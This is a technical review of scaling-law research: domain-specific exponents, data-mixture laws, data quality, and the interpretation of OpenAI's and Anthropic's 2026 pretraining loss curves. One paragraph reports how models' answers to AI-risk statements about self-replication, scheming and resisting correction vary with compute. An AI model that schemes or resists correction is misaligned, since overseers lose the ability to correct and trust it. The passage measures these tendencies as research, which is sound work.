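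## Whether exponents differ between domains, and what changing the data does

Pingjie Wang and colleagues tracked individual tokens and found that language models learn those in books earlier, on average, than those in code. A uniform delay shifts a loss curve without changing its slope, so this difference in timing alone does not give the two kinds of text different exponents. Researchers therefore have to measure each domain's exponent directly.

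### Test sets that improve at the same rate

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained transformers to translate English into German, using between 500,000 and 512 million pairs of sentences. They tested one model design on 14 sets of sentences from web pages, news, patents and Wikipedia, and fitted each loss curve with

L(D) = α·(1/D + C)^p

Here D is the number of sentence pairs and C reflects the model's limited capacity. When data is scarce, 1/D is much larger than C and the loss falls as D^(−p), so p is the data exponent. With unlimited data, the loss levels off at α·C^p.

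Most of the 14 test sets had similar exponents, with p about 0.28 on the main web test. Kaplan and colleagues had also found similar exponents for books, Wikipedia and web pages. The agreement across the 14 test sets is therefore further evidence that evaluation weights have little effect on the exponent.

Moderate differences between exponents could still go undetected. When Bansal and colleagues repeated small runs with different random samples of the data, the loss varied by up to 2%. In their simulations, noise of this size gave the exponent a standard deviation of 0.02. Two exponents with independent errors would have to differ by nearly 0.06 to be clearly distinguishable. A thousandfold increase in data would cut the loss by 82% with an exponent of 0.25 and by 88% with an exponent of 0.31.

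The agreement may also hold only when the amount of data is varied. Ghorbani and others had earlier increased the size of translation models instead, and performance scaled very differently on sentences originally written in English than on sentences translated into English from German.

### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

Small differences between exponents are easier to detect in the ratio of the losses on two groups of text, because some of the noise affects both losses and cancels. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fitted this ratio as a power of training compute. Its exponent is the difference between the two groups' exponents. If the group with the higher loss also has the larger exponent, the gap narrows.

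They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text: openly licensed documents, filtered web pages, and web pages supplemented with machine-written paraphrases. At each compute budget, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, they tried several combinations of model size and amount of data and used the best one.

The largest differences were between subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic fields. For models trained on the web pages with paraphrases, the loss over the full range of compute fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics questions (an exponent of 0.098) and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions (an exponent of 0.146). The gaps between science and other subjects also narrowed for the other two collections, although a 12% gap with the humanities remained for the filtered web pages.

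Two power laws with different exponents cross and then move apart, so the narrowing that Held and colleagues describe as convergence would not last if both trends continued. The humanities loss would drop below the science loss at about twice the largest budget and be a third lower by 10^24 operations. Part of the narrowing may also come from the test format, because the prompt lists the possible answers and the score depends on the probability of the full text of the correct one. Models can therefore improve by learning to repeat a listed answer.

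Exponents differed much less between varieties of written English. The test texts came from the International Corpus of English, which samples each country's writing in the same way. For every tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canadian English and hardly changed for Singaporean English. It widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigerian English and by 0.5 to 0.9 for Sri Lankan English. A change of 0.9 points corresponds to a difference in exponent of only about 0.004, but this still changed the order of some varieties. In the models trained on filtered web pages, Canadian and Sri Lankan English switched order at about 3 × 10^19 operations.

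Across ten varieties, the gap closed faster for countries that had more English-speaking internet users when the corpus was collected. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.84, depending on the training collection. The number of users did not predict the initial loss. This suggests that the amount of training text from a country affects the exponent more than the coefficient, but the number of users is only a rough proxy for it.

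Held and colleagues also found similar shifts between varieties when they trained larger models on a fixed amount of text. But when they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more text, the gaps stayed almost constant. Together with the translation results, this is some evidence that domains differ more in their parameter exponents than in their data exponents.

Differences in the floor could produce the same shifts, because these fits were made to the whole loss, including the floor. Suppose the reducible loss has an exponent of 0.1 for every variety of English, but makes up 50% of the loss on American texts and 46% on Sri Lankan ones. The whole-loss exponents would then be 0.050 and 0.046. That difference is about as large as any the study found between American English and another variety.

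The study also measures the probability that a model gives to the riskier answer on statements about AI risk. This probability rose slightly with compute for statements about self-improvement, influence and self-replication, but mostly stayed flat or fell for scheming and for resisting correction. All the averages stayed between about 49% and 53%, so they provide little evidence about scaling exponents.

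### Five families of languages

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, fitted separate exponents and floors for five language families. They trained more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on text in 23 languages. The table gives the fitted values and the local exponents they imply for the whole loss of a 397-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens of one family.

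| Family | Floor | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Whole-loss exponent, parameters | Whole-loss exponent, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 1.696 | 0.192 | 0.512 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| Romance | 1.303 | 0.229 | 0.557 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| Sino-Tibetan (Chinese) | 0.243 | 0.143 | 0.211 | 0.079 | 0.060 |
| Indic | 0.001 | 0.194 | 0.152 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Slavic | 0.001 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.068 |

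The fitted data exponents differ by a factor of five, but this is weaker evidence against a universal exponent than it looks. The two families with large data exponents also have high floors, and a higher floor always makes the rest of the curve steeper. The floors for the Slavic and Indic languages are implausibly low, since a value of 0.001 would make their text almost perfectly predictable. For the whole loss, including the floor, the data exponents differ by less than a factor of two.

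He and colleagues give no uncertainties for these constants. They show fitted curves for 50 and 100 billion training tokens, and a twofold range of data would be far too narrow to distinguish a floor from a slow decline. The parameter exponents are closer together, but without error estimates it is unclear whether 0.143 for Chinese differs from 0.229 for the Romance languages.

### Would the spread bend an aggregate curve?

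An aggregate curve flattens at a rate equal to the variance of its components' exponents, with each component weighted by its share of the loss. The next table applies this to the differences above. Its last column shows how far the aggregate exponent would fall over a millionfold increase in scale if each group followed its own power law throughout.

| Groups of text | Exponents | Uncertainty | Fall in aggregate exponent |
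|---|---|---|---|
| Translation test sets, data | mostly similar | standard deviation 0.02 | 0.006 or less |
| Varieties of English, compute | within about 0.006 of each other | sign tested at the 5% level | below 0.001 |
| MMLU humanities and science, compute | 0.146 and 0.098 | not available | 0.008 |
| Language families, parameters | 0.058 to 0.079 | not available | 0.001 |
| Language families, data | 0.050 to 0.092 | not available | 0.002 |

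For translation, the calculation assumes that the true exponents vary as much as the measurement noise does. For the language families, it uses the whole-loss exponents and the same number of test tokens for each family.

None of these spreads would visibly bend an aggregate curve, because even a fairly precise experiment measures an exponent only to within about 0.01. If an aggregate loss curve flattens noticeably, the more likely cause is a floor on the loss, or components within each domain that improve at different rates.

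The result would be different for the language families if their fitted data exponents were correct. The combined penalty for limited data would have a local exponent of 0.24 at 50 billion tokens and 0.19 at 500 billion. That bend would be visible only to someone who knew the exact floor for each family.

The weight an evaluation gives to each domain can also change the slope of the loss curve without making the curve bend. In the MMLU figures, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 29% on a humanities test and by 20% on a science test. Forecasts for one kind of test could therefore be far off for another. None of these comparisons includes computer code as a separate domain, although OpenAI's published loss record uses only code.

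### How the training mixture enters the law

Researchers have proposed several formulas for how the training weights affect the loss. He and colleagues multiply the Chinchilla formula for each language family by a power of its share of the training text, p:

L_i = (E_i + A_i/N^α_i + B_i/D^β_i) · p_i^(−γ_i)

A language family's share of the training data changes the height of its loss curve but not the curve's exponents. As evidence, He and colleagues show that the curves for different shares are nearly parallel on logarithmic axes. The fitted γ, which sets how strongly loss depends on share, ranges from 0.065 for Germanic to 0.140 for Indic languages, so doubling a family's share cuts its loss by 4% to 9%.

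Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, allow every training domain to affect the loss on a target domain. If h_i is the share of domain i in training, their simpler formula is

L = E + 1/(C₁·h₁^γ₁ + C₂·h₂^γ₂ + …) + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is a penalty for training on the wrong mixture, and it does not shrink with scale. In this additive law, the best mixture is the same at every scale. In a joint law, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change as models grow. The exponents do not depend on the mixture in either law.

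They tested the laws on seven domains, including books, GitHub code and Wikipedia. They fitted the constants to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of a 3-billion-parameter model. The average error was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint law, although the joint law was more accurate only on Wikipedia and arXiv papers. On GitHub code, its error was 2.5%, about twice that of the additive law.

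Shukor and colleagues also tried letting α and β depend on the mixture, and concluded that this brought no significant improvement. Yet this version had the lowest average error on the text models, 1.21%, and was more accurate than the joint law on five of the seven domains. It was also slightly better on vision models and slightly worse on models trained on both images and text. It needs about 15 more constants for seven domains, so these small gains are weak evidence that the exponents vary. The experiments show that fixed exponents predict losses well enough at a few times the original scale, but they don't establish that mixtures never affect the exponent.

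A floor that depends on the mixture is also hard to interpret. Unlimited training would include unlimited text from every domain in the mixture, however small its share. The proportions might still affect the model's predictions before the domain is clear from context, but that should matter only for the first few words. Most of the mixture penalty is therefore probably a loss that falls so slowly that it looks constant over the range of the experiments. If so, the formulas count part of the mixture's effect on the slope as an effect on the floor, and their forecasts for much larger models would overestimate the loss on domains with small shares.

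### Why domains affect one another

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, extend the quantization model to several domains. Each domain has its own list of skills, with frequencies that fall as a power of rank. All domains share the most common skills, such as basic grammar, but the rarer skills belong to one domain only. The model has room for a limited number of skills, N. If it learns the x_i most common skills of domain i, the reducible loss on that domain is c_i·x_i^(−b_i). The model divides its capacity in the way that minimises its average loss on the training mixture:

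h₁·c₁·x₁^(−b₁) + h₂·c₂·x₂^(−b₂) + …

Raising one domain's share of the training data makes its rare skills more valuable, so they displace skills from other domains. Suppose two domains are alike, with b = 0.083, and the share of one drops from 50% to 10%. If the skills they have in common use little capacity, that domain's part of the model's capacity falls from 50% to about 12%. Its reducible loss rises by 13%, and the other domain's falls by 5%.

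When all domains have the same exponent, each takes up a fixed fraction of the model's capacity as the model grows. The training mixture then affects only the coefficients, as in the scaling laws of Shukor and colleagues.

Domains with different exponents affect each other's slopes. At the best division of capacity, learning one more skill brings the same benefit in every domain, so h_i·c_i·b_i·x_i^(−b_i−1) is equal for all of them. As N grows, the domain with the smallest exponent, b_min, takes up nearly all the capacity. The loss on any other domain then falls with the exponent

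b_i·(1 + b_min)/(1 + b_i)

If models trained separately on two domains have exponents of 0.1 and 0.4, training on both domains together lowers the larger exponent to 0.31. In the limit of large models, this happens however small the share of data from the domain with the smaller exponent, so the exponent depends on which domains are in the mixture but not on their proportions.

This competition is compatible with an experiment by He and colleagues that may seem to contradict it. They fixed the share of Romance languages at 20% or 50% and varied the balance between Germanic and Slavic languages in the rest. The Romance loss hardly changed, and they concluded that each family's loss depends only on its own share. But swapping one competing family for another barely changes the total demand for capacity. If all three families had b = 0.083 and were otherwise alike, the reducible Romance loss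 would change by less than 0.5% even if the rest of the data went from an equal split between the other two families to only one of them.

Training on one domain can also lower the loss on another. When He and colleagues split the Indic languages into two groups, more text from one group lowered the loss on the other. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) disputes their assumption that such transfer stays within a language family. It compares two models with 684 million parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Chinese, Japanese and Spanish in different proportions. The models' losses on Chinese differed significantly, although the three languages belong to different families.

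Dai and Zheng point out that their capacity model implies the best training mixture always has the same proportions as the test, but in practice the two often differ. For a test that weighted seven domains equally, Shukor and colleagues calculated that the best mixture would take 25% of its text from C4, a cleaned web collection, and only 8% from GitHub.

To correct this, Dai and Zheng add a penalty for learning each skill from a limited number of examples:

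L_i = c_i·x_i^(−b_i) + A_i/(D·h_i)^a_i + E_i

The new term depends on D·h_i, the number of training tokens from domain i. Halving the domain's share therefore raises the term as much as halving the total data would. The best mixture gives extra weight to domains that are harder to learn. The floor no longer depends on the mixture, which avoids the problem with the earlier formulas.

They tested this version on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. Its average error on mixtures left out of the fit was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the additive law, and it needed 85 constants instead of 595. This is good evidence that domains compete, but weaker evidence about scaling exponents, because all 64 models had the same size and the same amount of training data. In further experiments, constants fitted to small models also predicted good mixtures for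 larger ones, with up to 1 billion parameters, though this is an easier test than predicting the slope of each domain's loss.

### Filtering, noise and synthetic text

Training data can also change in quality while its subject matter stays the same. Bansal and colleagues applied two filters to a noisy web collection of translated sentences. A single exponent, 0.278, fitted the filtered and unfiltered data, and only the coefficients differed. While data was scarce, text from the better filter was as useful as 1.8 times as much unfiltered text. But that filter removed 60% of the sentence pairs, so each filtered pair required 2.5 raw pairs. Filtering therefore saves training compute, but it can waste text when raw data is limited.

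Random errors had a similar effect. The researchers scrambled characters, deleted words and mismatched some sentence pairs. The exponent stayed near 0.30 whether the errors were in the English or the German text. When the errors were in the German sentences, which the model had to produce, it needed about three times as much data to match a model trained on clean text. With large amounts of data, its loss levelled off at a higher value.

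Machine-made data did change the exponent. Bansal and colleagues took the German side of their collection and had other models translate it into English. The exponent fell from about 0.28 to 0.19, so while data remained scarce, ten times the data cut the loss by 35% instead of 48%. The drop in the exponent is more than three times what their noise estimate would explain. Translating with larger models improved the coefficient but not the exponent.

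This is probably because translation models make systematic errors. Random misspellings average out over many examples, but consistent mistranslations do not. The result may not apply to the synthetic text used to train language models today, which often paraphrases existing documents. But it shows that changing the training data can affect the slope, even when many other kinds of change do not.

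Redundant data could also lower the exponent, as it does in the kernel regression that Bi and Calhoun analysed. If developers exhaust the varied text on the web and add text similar to what models have already been trained on, the loss could fall more slowly than earlier fits predict. But kernel regression is much simpler than a transformer, and the filtering experiments did not measure redundancy.

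### Better data at a fixed budget

Patel and Han estimate that between 2019 and 2025, compute efficiency rose 12.0-fold through better data and 3.7-fold through better model recipes. The data ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to collections such as Ultra-FineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's.

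The improvements from the data and from the recipe were mostly independent. A statistical model that adds one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variance in benchmark scores at 3.16 × 10^18 operations. If the factors of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply, the 2025 combination of data and recipe needs about 44 times less compute than the 2019 one.

These factors measure the horizontal distance between two curves at a budget of 10^19 operations. If the distance is the same at every budget, the curves are parallel and the exponent has not changed. With a compute exponent of 0.05, a permanent 12-fold gain in efficiency would lower the reducible loss by 12% at every scale. If the slope changed, the gain would grow or shrink with compute. For example, if the gain halved with every thousandfold increase in compute, the exponent would be 10% smaller with the new data, at 0.045 instead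 of 0.050.

Patel and Han suspect that the gain from better data shrinks for larger models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, but large ones may have enough to learn what is useful anyway. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it many times, which gives worse results than using more text of lower average quality.

The size of the collections could have the opposite effect. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, a model trained with 10^19 operations needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A model trained with 100 times as many operations needs about 58 billion, which would take more than six passes through OpenWebText. The advantage of the newer and larger collections could therefore grow with compute, even if the advantage of cleaner text shrinks.

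Gains from better recipes may not be constant either. Held and colleagues found that the Muon optimizer clearly beat the standard AdamW at small compute budgets, but its lead narrowed as compute increased.

A gain on question-answering benchmarks may not equal the gain in loss on any particular text. Extrapolating the gain to larger runs is also risky, since DeepMind's Gopher used about 58,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in this study. If the gain from data halved with every thousandfold increase in compute, it would be only fourfold at Gopher's scale.

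## Extending the loss curves of frontier models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss records covering several years, but their training recipes changed from model to model. Even with a fixed recipe, a forecast for a larger model depends on the range of scales the fit covers, the minimum loss it assumes, and whether model size and the amount of data were varied separately.

### The fitted range and the floor

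If a developer fits a power law to the losses of five models that span a factor of 100 in compute, with the same 1% scatter as in an earlier example, the exponent is again uncertain by about ±0.009. At a thousand times the compute of the largest model, the forecast loss is uncertain by about 8%, even if the power law continues unchanged. With a compute exponent of 0.05, a fivefold change in compute changes the loss by about the same amount.

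The assumed floor has little effect on the forecast for the next model but a large effect on forecasts for distant ones. All three curves in the table start at the same height and slope: a loss of 0.761 nats, the value for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and an assumed local exponent of 0.05 for the whole loss.

| Floor | Exponent of the reducible loss | Loss with 10 times the compute | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times |
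|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.678 | 0.539 | 0.381 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.447 |
| 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.687 | 0.595 | 0.535 |

After a tenfold increase, the forecasts differ by only about 1%. So a developer can predict the next model's loss well without knowing the floor, but a successful prediction is weak evidence that the assumed floor is right.

### Training every model at the same ratio

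Many scaling studies train all their models with the same number of tokens per parameter, often the 20 or so used for Chinchilla. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain why this makes the fitted law unreliable at other ratios. If D = kN for every model, the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

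When α and β are equal, the two penalties merge:

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α)

The training runs then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. This doesn't affect forecasts for larger models at the same ratio. But suppose the developer keeps the model size fixed and trains on ten times as many tokens, with both exponents at 0.35. The extra tokens cut the reducible loss by 14% if limited data causes a quarter of it, and by 41% if limited data causes three quarters. Both cases fit runs at a single ratio equally well.

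Real exponents are rarely identical, but they are often close. Kricheli and colleagues use a condition number to measure how strongly small errors in the data can distort A and B. When all runs share one ratio, this number grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. The gap was 0.06 in the original Chinchilla fit and about 0.02 in the refit, so the condition number is about nine times larger for the refit. If both exponents are exactly 1/3, as *Neural Scaling Universality* predicts, runs at one ratio cannot separate A from B.

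To test this, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. In 97.3% of comparisons, designs that did not tie the amount of data to model size predicted held-out models better than a design with 12 fixed ratios of data to model size. All the models were small and shared one architecture and training recipe, but the algebra behind the result doesn't depend on model size.

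Kricheli and colleagues also checked whether 24 published designs had a wide enough spread of ratios. Eleven passed and 13 failed, including three that used a single ratio. The Chinchilla experiments passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most failures were moderate, meaning the fit was still usable but didn't determine the split between size and data well. They also cite a survey of more than 50 studies in which the fitted law shifted substantially with the range of ratios included. Some of the disagreement between published exponents may therefore come from the choice of training runs.

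### Power laws with breaks

A forecaster can also let the exponent change along the curve. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula called a broken neural scaling law, which joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

L(x) = E + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

The exponent of the reducible loss is c₀ far below the break at scale d and c₀ + c₁ far above it, so the curve becomes steeper if c₁ is positive and flatter if it is negative. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three constants.

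The sum of two power laws is a special case. With exponents of 0.4 and 0.1 and equal weights, it can be written as

x^(−0.4) + x^(−0.1) = x^(−0.4)·(1 + x^0.3)

This is a broken power law with d = 1, c₀ = 0.4, c₁ = −0.3 and f = 1/0.3. In such a mixture, the difference between the exponents determines both the size of the break and how gradual it is. The general formula also allows sharper breaks and breaks that steepen the curve, which this mixture cannot produce. A good fit therefore describes the curve's shape but does not identify a mechanism.

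The formula also can't be used to predict a sharp break beyond the data. For example, if the exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.15 with f = 1, it has already reached 0.059 at a tenth of the break's scale, which a very precise experiment might detect. If the break is sharper, with f = 0.2, the exponent is still 0.050001 at that point, which gives almost no warning. In both cases, the reducible loss at ten times the break's scale is about 21% lower than a straight-line extrapolation would give.

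### When the recipe changes too

A record of models released over several years combines growth in scale with better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, separated the two using the published losses of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as using more parameters and data:

N_eff = N·e^(a·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b·(Y − Y₀))

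Here Y is the year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement. Putting these effective quantities into the Chinchilla formula lowers its coefficients over time without changing its exponents. On this assumption, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, so a year of better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.7. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed more than better methods to the overall fall in loss.

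Ho and colleagues left the floor out of most of their fits because they could not estimate it well from their data, and found that this made little difference to the halving time. They also tried formulas with varying exponents, including exponents that changed over time. These explained 88% to 91% of the variance in held-out data, compared with about 91% for their preferred formula. Eleven years of published results were therefore not enough to show whether better methods only lower the curve or also make it steeper, and the records from OpenAI and Anthropic contain far fewer models.

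### OpenAI's record

In November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models (models that have only been pretrained) on the company's held-out code. The table gives some of the values, four of which are taken from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Released | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 |
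| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | not released | 0.732 |

Cotra and colleagues got their slopes of 0.022 and 0.156 a year by leaving the internal model out of the fit and using two straight lines that meet in February 2026. METR has since widened its estimate of the speed-up from about seven times to between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

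Release date is a poor substitute for scale. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that GPT-4.5 did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. Between GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.07 a year, which is three times the earlier rate rather than seven times. Part of the bend may therefore be due to OpenAI's choice to release smaller models for most of 2025.

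The internal model is about 0.03 below GPT-6.2 Astra, which equals a little over two months of progress at the new rate. Since companies have models internally before they release them, this gap is not evidence of a further acceleration.

### Anthropic's record

Kaplan responded in December 2026 with a loss curve for Anthropic's models. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 0.279 for three Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025. In 2026, the loss was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. Three internal models reached 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

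*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each laboratory uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. For example, a loss per byte is smaller than a loss per token, and repetitive text is easier to predict than varied text. Anthropic's lower losses therefore do not mean that its models predict text better.

The next table compares proportional changes, so that differences in units don't affect the result. The OpenAI figures use METR's fitted slopes, and the Anthropic figures use the first and last models of each period.

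| Laboratory and period | Fall in loss per year | Proportional fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.4% |
| OpenAI, after February 2026 | 0.156 | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2023 to April 2026 | 0.020 | 7% |
| Anthropic, April to November 2026 | 0.043 | 17% |

The recent rates are about the same, and the main difference is in the earlier period. Techkoll reports that METR likewise suggests Anthropic's acceleration is less clear partly because its loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The match in the recent rates is partly luck, since the last figure drops to 12% if Anthropic's series stops at Fable 5.2, which 机器之心 dates to September. The test texts may also have different loss floors, which would affect the proportional rates even if the models improved equally.

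Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan's explanation, according to 机器之心, is that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities. Under a fixed training recipe, the 24% fall in loss from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2 would have required about 260 times the compute if the exponent were 0.05, but only 16 times if it were 0.10. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from better recipes without knowing the compute used for each model.

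### What the bend says about mixtures

The steepening of OpenAI's curve doesn't rule out a fixed-weight sum of power laws. Such a sum can't steepen on logarithmic axes, but testing for this requires a fixed training recipe and an axis that measures scale, and OpenAI's record has neither. The proportional fall in loss per year is roughly the local exponent multiplied by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute, which includes the benefit of better methods. For OpenAI, this product rose about eightfold, which could reflect a change in the exponent, the growth in effective compute, or both.

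If effective compute had grown fivefold every year throughout, the exponent would have had to jump from 0.015 to 0.12. Under a fixed training recipe, no sum of power laws could produce that jump, and a sum of abrupt improvements could do so only if models happened to reach a large cluster of learning times in early 2026.

If the exponent stayed constant instead, the growth in effective compute must have increased:

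| Exponent of the whole loss | Yearly growth before February 2026 | Yearly growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 times | 45 times |
| 0.10 | 1.3 times | 7 times |
| 0.15 | 1.2 times | 4 times |

The early figures are surprisingly low. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone had the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.7 each year. With an exponent of 0.10, the later growth of 7 times a year would need only that rate of improvement and 2.5 times as much compute each year. The slow period before 2026 may therefore need more explanation than the fast one after it. This conclusion depends on the exponent for OpenAI's code, a figure the company has not published. It also applies Ho and colleagues' estimate to code, although they measured progress on ordinary English text.

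The test set contains only code, so a shift in evaluation weights between code and other domains cannot have caused the bend, and the record cannot show whether domains improve at different rates. But code has different components, such as comments, variable names and boilerplate, and the average over them could follow either kind of mixture.

### Delayed research and compute

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that mostly public information can explain the bend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Once it solved that problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing capacity that earlier models had left idle. gw calls this the null hypothesis,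 which other explanations should have to beat.

Delayed research could explain a fall of this size. Over nine months at METR's later slope, the loss drops by 0.117. That requires about 4 times as much effective compute if the exponent is 0.10, and about 17 times as much if it is 0.05. Two years of progress at the rate estimated by Ho and colleagues would multiply effective compute by about 7. Delayed research could therefore account for the whole fall if the exponent is 0.10, or for much of it if the exponent is 0.05 and compute also grew. This calculation may overstate the contribution of delayed research, because OpenAI had presumably already used some of that research in the models it released before the bend.

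There was plausibly also time for at least one larger run. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and by outside estimates the largest training runs take three to four months.

This account is specific to OpenAI, so it does not explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. It also implies that the slope of OpenAI's loss curve should become shallower again once the company has used up the delayed research and idle capacity, though not necessarily as shallow as it was before 2026.

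### Better data

Better training data could have a large effect on this particular test. Besides including more code in training, OpenAI could have selected that code more carefully or generated new examples.

General improvements in data quality seem too slow to cause the bend alone. Patel and Han estimate a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.5-fold a year, while the bend would require a 4- to 17-fold gain in nine months. But they scored their models on question answering, and a deliberate shift towards code could help much more on a test made only of code. Later models might also have learned the test codebase's naming conventions and internal libraries from its other files, even if OpenAI had kept the test files out of training.

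### AI-assisted research

AI systems may also have sped up the research behind the newer models. The best evidence concerns Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads METR's assessment of the company as evidence that extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. Davidson adds that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater research effort.

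A doubling is close to the change in Anthropic's proportional rate, which rose from 7% a year to between 12% and 17%. A doubling alone is too small to explain the four- to tenfold change at OpenAI. The timing also counts against AI assistance as the main reason OpenAI's bend began. If Brockman's description is right, much of the research behind Spud dates from 2024 and 2025, when AI systems were less useful to researchers. AI assistance could still have contributed more to the models that followed.

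nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, offers a reason for caution about such trend breaks. On a public index of capabilities, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company had one such break, so the later one might be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning arriving at a different time. That argument does not carry over directly to pretraining loss, which doesn't include reinforcement learning. But it shows how one laboratory's delayed adoption of a method can look like a general acceleration. The two loss records steepened at closer to the same time, which fits a shared cause somewhat better, though with only two companies this could easily be a coincidence.

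### Measurement artefacts

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published values may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 3% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 3%, or 0.027 nats, even though the model predicts the code equally well. At the old rate of progress, the loss took more than a year to fall by that amount.

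Such an error would make progress before 2026 look too slow. Correcting it would raise the early slope to roughly 0.03 a year, making the later slope about five times as steep as the early one instead of seven. The tokenizer change came well before the bend, so it cannot have caused the fall in 2026.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Every model predicts the same text, so unusually easy or hard text shifts all the losses in the same direction, and comparing models partly cancels the effect. The greater risk is that models improve faster or more slowly on this small sample of one company's code than on code in general.

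Some changes in training can also shift the loss without an equal change in what the model has learned. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate shrinks at the end of pretraining and adding other training objectives. Kaplan was explaining how a developer could make its loss look worse under a future limit, but the same changes can make past models hard to compare. Only a large and well-timed change of this kind would produce a fall of more than 0.1 nats across several models.

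### Data that would separate the explanations

Raschka reads OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining is not reaching a plateau. The chart supports that conclusion whichever explanation is right, unless the fall is an artefact. A forecast needs more detail, because the explanations predict different results in measurements that the companies could publish:

| Explanation | Loss against compute | Loss on other kinds of text | Progress after 2026 |
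|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed research and compute | Much of the fall follows from one new recipe and larger runs | Falls too | Slows again |
| Better data for code | Curve for code drops or steepens | Falls less | Depends on the supply of new data |
| AI-assisted research | Each new recipe improves on the last sooner than before | Falls too | Stays fast or speeds up |
| Measurement artefact | Bend shrinks with a consistent measure | No matching bend | Unpredictable |

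Each frontier model used a different recipe, so final losses and total compute would not be enough to extend their loss curves. The most useful experiment would train a series of small models with each of the recipes from 2023, 2025 and 2026. If the curves are parallel, the newer recipes lowered the coefficients and left the exponent unchanged. If the slopes differ, extrapolating the older curve would give the wrong loss for large models trained with the newer recipe. Each series should cover several ratios of tokens to parameters, to separate the benefit of larger models from the benefit of more data.

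The companies could then evaluate the same small models on code, mathematics, fiction and other text, and report losses per byte to remove the effect of the tokenizer. If the curve for any domain steepened under a fixed recipe, that would be evidence against a sum of power laws in that domain. They could also record the loss on every token to see whether the recent gains came from tokens that earlier models had never learned or from small improvements on many tokens.

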